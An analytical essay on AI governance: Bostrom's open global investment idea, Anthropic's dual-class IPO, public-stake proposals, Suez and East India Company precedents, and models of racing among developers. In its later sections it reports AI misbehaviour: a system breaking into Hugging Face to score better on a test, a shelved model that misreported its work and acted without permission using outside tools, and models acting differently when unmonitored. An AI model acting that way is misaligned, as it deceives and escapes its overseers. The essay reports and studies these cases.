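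The company would have stronger internal controls than most large firms, with a board that met more often and had its own resources for oversight. The host government would keep its power to block unsafe work and products. But Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with very fast AI progress, so he suggests that executives meet regularly with a government task force, or that officials work inside the company.

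The promise to investors conflicts with the power to regulate. A government that can halt a company's most valuable work can wipe out most of its share price without taking any shares, and it can always give safety as the reason. Bostrom acknowledges this problem and says investors may need extra safeguards if the government becomes deeply involved. But safeguards that stop officials from harming investors for bad reasons could also delay justified interventions.

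In the one-company version (OGI-1), governments help a single firm get far ahead. They could give it subsidies, keep advanced chips from its competitors, and let it buy those competitors without an antitrust case. In the many-company version (OGI-N), several firms compete and none gets this help. Bostrom does not choose between the two, because the choice depends largely on whether competition makes AI more dangerous. The many-company version is close to what the United States has now, and Bostrom wrote the paper partly to argue against moving away from the current arrangement, especially by nationalising the companies.

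He gives three reasons for OGI. The first is that property and company law have been used for centuries, whereas a new institution for AGI would face its hardest test with no track record. The second is that wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries, such as a senator or a Chinese official with money in the company, a personal reason to oppose seizing or sabotaging it. A rival state could also buy a share of the first AGI instead of racing to build its own. The third is that OGI could realistically happen, because it requires little of the companies and governments that already have power, and private investors could pay for it.

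Like MacAskill and Hadshar, Bostrom wants an interim arrangement, which in his case would last until superintelligence arrives.

Foreign governments have reasons to prefer a consortium. A company pays most of its tax where it is based, so the United States would collect part of the profits before foreign shareholders got theirs. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States also reviews purchases that affect national security. It can block a foreign buyer from taking control of a company, and sometimes even from buying a large minority stake, and it can restrict a foreign investor's votes and access to information. If the US government came to regard AGI as a military technology, the foreigners whom OGI is meant to reassure might get a share of the profits but no say in the company's decisions.

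### Profits without votes

A share usually combines a claim on profits with a right to vote, but a company can issue shares with almost any mix of the two. For example, a company with Bostrom's three classes of shares might issue 1,000 shares.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 31.1% |
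| B | 99 | 10 | 990 | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 34.6% |

The owner of the single C share gets 0.1% of the profits and 34.6% of the votes. The A and B holders could outvote her, but hundreds of scattered people would have to agree. If she also buys 45 of the B shares, she has a majority, with 1,450 of the 2,890 votes, but gets only 4.6% of the profits.

Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread. He suggests that anyone in the world might buy A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes. Votes would then be a reward for cooperation. But he also suggests giving C shares to founders and other key parties, and whoever hands out those shares largely decides who controls the company.

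Shareholders also vote on only some company decisions. They elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes, but even a majority shareholder usually has to influence decisions about training, release or military use through the directors.

### What Anthropic's investors bought

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has now tested how much control investors will demand. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*), so the public bought about 6% of it.

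These buyers own Class A shares, which carry one vote each but can never total more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other 50.1% through a single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share has no claim on profits and that Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Anthropic warned buyers that their votes would generally not affect the outcome.

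Anthropic's founders do not fully control the company either. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a disclosure to investors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and one of them is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The founders' share is decisive in elections for the other directors and in most other shareholder votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share ceases to exist if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

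Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other large technology companies accepted even less voting power. They paid about $26 billion for Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no votes except where the law requires them.

Anthropic's offering supports part of the case for OGI by showing that a frontier developer can raise an enormous sum from the public without a treaty or government money. But a foreign government that buys Class A shares will get almost no say over AGI, so the offering does little to give rival states the share of control that Bostrom hopes will reduce their need to race.

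He allows for rules that protect a company's mission from its new investors. An executive might have trouble telling stock analysts that the company had given up billions of dollars because its models might be conscious. A trust with no money at stake could defend that decision better than shareholders could. But the trust would keep control away from the investors, so a company has to choose how much mission protection and how much investor control to give up.

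OpenAI has not yet had to make that choice in public. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out going public that year. He said it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

### Public stakes in AI companies

Most people cannot afford many shares, so several American proposals would give the public a stake without anyone having to buy one. They differ in whether the public would get control or only income.

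Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would transfer both. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as the one Norway built from its oil revenue. Like Baig and Annett, Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public deserves a share because it produced the training data, which he says the companies mostly took without permission or payment. His bill, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies that also have other large businesses would have to separate those from their AI business.

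The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the bill would forbid the fund to sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. For the fund to receive 5% of the value of its shares, the companies would have to pay 5% to their other shareholders as well. Anthropic, at its offering price, would have to pay out $75 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit, so the first cheques could be much smaller than $1,000.

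A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would choose nominees from it, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it could not pass one alone. Sanders also wants the government to have as many board seats as the other owners, which would give it a more direct say in decisions about training and release. Because the commission would vote in every large AI company, the bill would leave many systems in competition but give one public body strong influence over all of them.

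However, half the shares may not carry half the votes. Anthropic's Class A shares carry 49.9% of the vote, so a fund that owned half of them would have about 25%. The trust would still choose most of the directors. To get the control Sanders promises, Congress would have to change the company's voting rules as well as take its stock.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

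The Trump administration's interest in public stakes is vaguer. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the president telling reporters in June that making Americans partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing". Trump left open whether their shares would carry votes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for such a plan, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. When the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and promised to vote with the company's directors on most matters. A similar deal with an AI company would transfer income but very little formal control. The administration held early talks with Anthropic, but the government was not among the investors the company named in November.

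OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Altman has floated a version in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). This would give the funds income but no control, because 5% of the votes is too few to decide anything. Anthropic has already put about 5% of its stock, worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These are Class N shares, which carry no votes. Neither idea has led to a national fund.

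Companies may have selfish reasons to offer the public a small stake. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The point about regulation is plausible because the Treasury and every citizen with a stake would lose money if a regulator halted a model. A company that gave away 5% of its stock might therefore gain many allies against strict rules, and a public stake without votes could leave the public with less control than it had before.

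### Seizure and the Suez Canal Company

The obvious objection to OGI is that governments will break their promises once AGI is valuable enough. Bostrom takes this seriously and thinks AGI companies could be easier targets than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by spreading factories and jobs across many politicians' districts. An AGI company might make huge profits with few employees, and voters might blame it for putting them out of work.

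His answer combines several protections. Governments could write their promises into laws and treaties. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, and other countries could have a technical means of jointly shutting down the company's data centres if the host country broke its promises. Above all, he relies on politicians and business leaders, including those in the host country, to defend a company they have invested in.

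The Suez Canal Company is a hard test for this approach. The French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps founded it in 1858 as a "universal" company and offered its 400,000 shares to investors in many countries. French buyers took just over half. Few people bought the shares he had reserved for Britain, Russia, Austria and the United States, and Egypt's ruler ended up with about 44%. His successor ran short of money and sold them to the British government in 1875 for about £4 million.

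Britain's 44% stake gave it very little formal control. Shareholders had one vote for every 25 shares, up to a maximum of ten votes each, so Britain's roughly 177,000 shares carried only ten votes. Britain also negotiated for three seats on the board. The cap stopped a very rich owner from taking over, which is the opposite of the effect of Bostrom's C shares. Britain gained real power over the canal only in 1882, when its army occupied Egypt.

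The last British troops left the canal zone in June 1956. On 26 July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company, a week after the United States and Britain withdrew offers to help pay for a dam at Aswan. He said the company took in £35 million a year and Egypt received only £1 million. Israel attacked Egypt in October under a secret plan made with Britain and France, which then landed troops near the canal. But the United States opposed the invasion and refused to help Britain support the pound. British and French forces left in December, and Egypt kept the canal.

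Nasser had promised to compensate the shareholders, and in 1958 Egypt agreed to pay them 28.3 million Egyptian pounds. The shareholders also kept the company's assets outside Egypt, so they saved a good part of their money, but they never regained their say in running the canal.

Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal Company is evidence against relying on foreign shareholders for protection. Britain was a major shareholder with a far stronger army than Egypt's, but it could neither prevent the seizure nor reverse it. If the United States seized an AGI company, foreign shareholders would have even less chance of reversing it, because the United States has the world's strongest military.

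Egypt could not take the Suez Canal company's foreign property, which gives some support to keeping assets abroad. This is easier for AI companies in one way, because they can store a copy of a model's weights in another country, whereas nobody could move the canal. But a government that seized one copy would have the whole model, and each extra copy would give spies another target.

Egypt also lacked the local owners on whom Bostrom's argument relies. He notes that multinational companies sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts. Egypt's rulers had sold both their shares and their claim to 15% of the canal's profits by 1880, so few powerful Egyptians had much to lose when Nasser nationalized the canal. Americans own much of the American AI industry, so Britain's treatment of one of its own companies is a closer comparison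 for what the US government might do.

### The East India Company

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the middle of the eighteenth century this shareholder-owned company had its own army. It defeated the Mughal emperor's forces, and in 1765 he gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which left it governing some 20 million people.

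Anyone who held £500 of East India Company stock could vote at shareholders' meetings. Before important votes, wealthy owners split their holdings among friends so that each friend could vote. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that people bought the stock less for the dividends than for influence over "the appointment of the plunderers of India", since the company could give lucrative posts to their relatives and allies. He thought no other rulers had ever been so indifferent to the happiness of their subjects, because most of the shareholders would lose nothing if the country they governed were ruined.

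The people of Bengal had no votes in the East India Company. In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed between one million and ten million of them, and the company kept collecting its taxes. In 1771 it raised its annual dividend to 12.5%.

Parliament then took control in steps. The company was close to bankruptcy in 1772 and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and attached conditions in the Regulating Act. The Act named a governor-general and a council to run Bengal, and required the directors to show ministers their letters about government and revenue. It also doubled the shareholding needed for a vote to £1,000 and capped the largest shareholders at four votes each. This was mainly monitoring, in Fama and Jensen's terms, because the company still made most of the decisions.

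In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed giving the company's powers to seven commissioners named by Parliament. All seven supported his coalition. His opponents said he wanted the company's jobs and money for his friends, and the House of Lords rejected the bill. Sanders's seven-member commission would face the same suspicion. His bipartisan list is a partial safeguard, though the president would still choose from it.

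The India Act of 1784 went further than the first law. It kept the directors but let a board of ministers and other royal advisers direct the company's civil, military and tax affairs. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments, but shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the government's board had approved. After a large rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. Shareholders continued to receive dividends of 10.5% a year until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock.

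This history supports Bostrom's belief that influential owners at home can protect a company. Many members of Parliament held its stock, and the government treated investors generously even as it took over their powers. But it protected their income much better than their right to decide, and under OGI foreigners would buy shares partly to get that right. The gradual approach also did terrible harm to people who owned nothing. The company and its shareholders kept at least some political power in India for 93 years after 1765.

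Parliament could move slowly because the company still depended on it for loans, military help and the renewal of its charter. A government might not get a second or third attempt to control a company that had built superintelligence and could fund and defend itself.

### Votes for those who can pay

When a company sells votes, richer buyers can buy more of them. At Anthropic's offering price, buying 20% of the company would cost a country $300 billion, which is more than most countries produce in a year. Even 1% would cost $15 billion.

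Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence under OGI, but he compares this with a national project in the United States, which would give foreigners no votes and, by his calculation, spread influence even less equally. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them and let those people decide how to use the votes.

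His comparison is a good argument against favouring a national project because it would be more inclusive, but a weaker one against a consortium that reserves some equity for every country, as MacAskill's does. Letting institutions buy shares for the poor does not help much either, because the governments and charities that serve the poorest people tend to have the least money and would need someone to give them shares. Bostrom mentions that a fund controlled by the United Nations might ideally own some, but he does not explain who would pay for them.

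Wide ownership can also leave a few firms with much of the voting power, because many people invest through funds whose managers vote on their behalf. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He compares these firms to elected politicians, who also make decisions for many people, but savers have less control over funds than citizens have over politicians. Citizens have one vote each, however poor they are, and can help remove a politician at the next election. Savers usually pick a fund for its fees and returns, and if they dislike how it votes, they can do little except move their money.

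### Profit and haste

Investors want returns, so a company that answers to them may release models before they are safe. Bostrom replies that the host government can forbid a dangerous release, and that American law gives the directors of even ordinary companies considerable freedom to put other aims ahead of immediate profit. He adds that shareholders have interests beyond the share price, since AGI will affect the rest of their lives.

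How well the last reply works depends on what else the shareholders own. In an invented example, releasing a model would add $100 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, but would carry a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $20 trillion of damage to other property. The company's expected loss is $15 billion, so the release looks excellent for the company. An investor who owns 1% of the company and nothing else gains $1 billion and has an expected loss of $0.15 billion. But an investor who also owns 1% of the other property has a further expected loss of $2 billion, and should vote against the release.

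OGI would therefore encourage caution if most votes belonged to people with money spread across the whole economy. Anthropic's structure is nearly the reverse, because funds that own a little of everything can buy only Class A shares, while the founders, who each own about 240 million shares worth $20 billion at the offering price, have the deciding vote. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity weakens their financial motive, and the trustees who choose most of the directors have none. Even a perfectly diversified investor would count only damage to things people own, because the deaths of people with no property would hardly affect her portfolio.

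Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objects that OGI would reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies for endangering everyone else. Bostrom replied that governments do not currently tax people for increasing the risk of extinction, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had. He thinks moral praise and blame are better tools. That is a fair reply about past actions, but investors will also consider the rewards when deciding which companies to fund next. Bostrom accepts that OGI could allow higher taxes, as long as they do not approach 100%, and a government that wanted to discourage recklessness could announce such taxes in advance.

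Public ownership would not remove the pressure to hurry. Sanders points to Alaska, which has paid its residents an annual dividend from an oil-funded investment fund for decades, and Alaskans came to rely on the money. When Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016 because of a budget crisis, many voters turned against him, and the next governor won office in 2018 after promising to restore it. A commission that controlled half of every large AI company might have good reasons to vote for a pause, but the president and senators who appointed its members would have to explain the smaller cheques to voters.

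## Does having more developers raise the risk of catastrophe?

Having more AI developers leads to less care and more danger under some conditions but not others, and those conditions matter more than the number of developers. A developer with no close rival can slow down even if its shareholders or voters want money quickly. People who want a single authority over AI believe that competing developers cannot slow down, and that adding more of them would therefore increase the danger.

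### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

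A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. If µ is small, the teams are so closely matched that whoever cuts the most corners is likely to win. If µ is large, the most capable team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners gains little.

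If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

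In this formula, enmity matters exactly as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging five companies that only mildly resent each other's success into one national project might therefore make the world no safer if that project then faced a foreign project it dreaded.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong teams are more careful. If every team knows every capability, the leader can add precautions only until the second team would find it worth cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader reaches that point sooner when its lead is narrow, so a narrow lead means low safety. These are the risks of disaster that their formulas give for two teams and for five:

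| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. The exception disappears once the teams can see each other's capabilities, because the top two of five teams are more likely to be almost level. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they know a good deal about each other's capabilities. Keeping capabilities secret might make the race safer, but Armstrong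 and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

The racing model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that precautions always reduce speed. It leaves out regulators and customers who prefer a safer product. It also assumes that a team can be completely safe if it chooses to be. A lone team would have no reason to choose otherwise, so in the model a single project carries no risk. This greatly understates the risk from a single authority, which could be careless even without rivals, or could try hard and still not know how to make its AI safe.

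### The unilateralist's curse

Teams in a race take risks because they want to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that a group can also take too many risks when everyone in it wants only what is best for all. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't, but only one person had to misjudge the risk, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

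In their model, any of *N* people can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that somebody does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time, but in a group of four, at least one person makes it about 50% of the time.

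This applies most clearly to the release of model weights. If ten developers have models that could help someone make a weapon and nine decide not to publish the weights, the tenth can still publish its own, and nobody can take them back.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, or treat everyone else's inaction as a sign that they may be wrong. Failing that, they should leave the decision to the group, for example by majority vote, even if they still disagree. A vote works best when people's mistakes are at least partly independent. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because the most pessimistic person would then decide, and the group would miss good opportunities. The United Nations Security Council has this problem with its vetoes, and an AI consortium that gave every member a veto over training would have it too.

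Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their case against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also raises this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. The objection is a good reason to protect employees who expose dangerous AI projects, but a weaker reason to let each developer decide for itself about a release that might kill millions, because the world could have survived the beneficial acts of defiance in the past if they had gone wrong.

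### Five holders and one

Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has an independent 10% chance of acting disastrously, whether from malice, carelessness or bad judgement. With one holder, the risk of disaster is 10%. With five holders, any of whom could cause a disaster alone, the world avoids one only if all five behave well. The chance of that is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the risk is 41%.

Now suppose the disaster happens only if a majority of the five holders act disastrously. The chance that three, four or five do so is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.9%, which is less than a tenth of the 10% risk with a single holder.

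Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If one holder's AI designs a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, the other four can't undo the damage by being responsible. But if one holder's AI attacks power grids and the other four can find and repair the weak points first, a single bad holder may do little damage. Even a modest defence can matter. If it takes at least two of the five to cause a disaster, the risk is 8.1%, slightly lower than with one holder.

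A rule that a majority must approve dangerous actions would help less than a good defence, because it covers only what the holders choose to put to a vote. It wouldn't cover a spy stealing the weights or a model escaping its developer's control.

The figures are also based on the assumption that the holders fail independently. If all five used the same training method and it had a hidden flaw, they might all fail together. In the middle column of this table, there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every holder fail, and enough separate risk to keep each holder's total at 10%.

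| Five holders, each with a 10% risk | Unrelated failures | Partly shared failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can cause the disaster | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| It takes a majority | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

Five identical holders are as dangerous as one, so similarity reduces both the added risk of having many developers where attack has the advantage and the added safety where defence does. Real developers are probably somewhere in the middle column, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. *The Wall Street Journal* described the summer of 2026 as one in which AI systems went rogue across the industry (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*), which suggests that several companies shared some of the causes.

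Competition might also raise each holder's risk above 10%, if the racing model is right that rivals take fewer precautions. If it takes a majority of holders to cause a disaster, five unrelated holders would become as dangerous as one careful holder at 10% only once competition raised each one's risk to about 25%. If any holder can cause a disaster alone, each of the five would have to reduce its risk to about 2% for the group to be as safe as that single holder.

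### Merging the Western projects

A merger of American companies would exclude China's developers, so it would not produce the single holder in the worked example. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the effects of such a merger.

The clearest benefit of a single project is that Western companies would no longer race each other. Hadshar and Davidson suspect this benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams within the project might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies without merging them. Rivalry can also encourage safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference, but customers can't easily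 detect a flaw that appears only when a model detects no sign of monitoring.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A project with all of the West's computing power might move faster, which could make the race less dangerous because a country with a long lead has time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to hold the American project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. The merged American project could lose time to bureaucracy and come up with fewer new ideas. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to defend a pause even with a long enough lead.

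Merging the developers into one project could also make theft either easier or harder. One project would have fewer security systems for a spy to break into, and it would probably have the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it would face more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies put together, it would have more staff to bribe and more buildings to enter. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but that thieves would also try harder, so it would do more to keep out weaker thieves than China. Keeping out weaker thieves would still be very valuable if any one holder of the weights could cause a disaster.

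They think it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". Their main concern is that a single project would concentrate power and might seize it, rather than that it might cause an accident. They don't expect a merger to do much to prevent AI from escaping human control, because it would probably intensify the race with China, and because they think regulation could deal with the worst of the race at home.

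They acknowledge that this could be wrong in several ways. It may be possible to secure one project but not several. Regulation may fail. China may not have enough chips to speed up, or somebody may design a single project with checks that work. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so a reader who thinks it is much higher, and that a merger would reduce it, could accept most of their analysis and still want the merger.

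The assumption about regulation looks weaker two years later, since American developers still don't need permission to start a training run. But this counts against a merged project too. As Hadshar and Davidson say, a good single project and a good set of regulated projects both depend on a competent government, so a country that can't manage one may not be able to manage the other.

They think choosing a good version of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. In one version they like, a central project would handle only initial training and safety tests, and would share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. In another, several projects would continue, but each would need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable AI. This second version puts many systems under one decision-maker, and it addresses the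 domestic race without creating a single project that could seize power.

### How developers behaved in 2026

Companies sometimes held back in 2026 while their rivals carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. By the time of the pause, an AI system had already broken into the site to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

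In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

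This is evidence that competition does not always force a company to release what it has built. It is weaker evidence about dangers to outsiders, because few customers would want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix that. The decision also concerned release, not training. OpenAI said it would turn to making future models safer, and it expected them to be more capable than the one it had shelved.

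Anthropic's delay is a better test. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its security and alignment work first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. Customers would not have noticed anything if training had started on schedule, so the delay looks more like caution for its own sake.

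The delay may not have slowed dangerous AI by much. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

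Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the training delay. If the wait applied throughout the period of fast progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

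These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. If 100 extra people make the next model noticeably safer, the delay could be worth much more than three days, but outsiders have little way of checking whether they do. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of initial training and planned to use its chips on later stages anyway.

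Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained to Fortune (2026) in September about earlier temporary slowdowns. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company making decisions as it goes along. Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One of those critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, thinks Amodei really wants to keep going at full speed.

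Amodei believes competition can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also accepts that commercial pressure causes a race to the bottom, and that a company leading the field speeds everyone up.

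He refuses to stop altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Another of StanislavKrym's readers explained the reasoning with invented numbers. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, each will keep going even though all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down.

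Perhaps the strongest evidence that competition makes it harder to be careful is that people inside the competing companies are asking for common rules. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases, and would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but warn that a developer could deliberately build a very capable model that scores badly. Such rules could also suit large companies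 for selfish reasons, but they would make little sense if each company could easily be as careful as it liked on its own.

National rules can only partly reduce the risk. Lifland argues that making it very small would require slowing AI progress for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants a pause followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. The lead over China would also limit how long a single American project could slow down.

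### Models that anyone can copy

Publishing a model's weights puts far more people in control of a model than founding another company does, and merging the companies that keep their weights private would not affect models that are already public. How much these extra people add to the danger depends on the kind of attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism together as misuses of AI, but defenders are better placed against cyberattacks. The owner of a computer system can repair a weakness once someone has found it, while no equivalent repair protects people from a pathogen.

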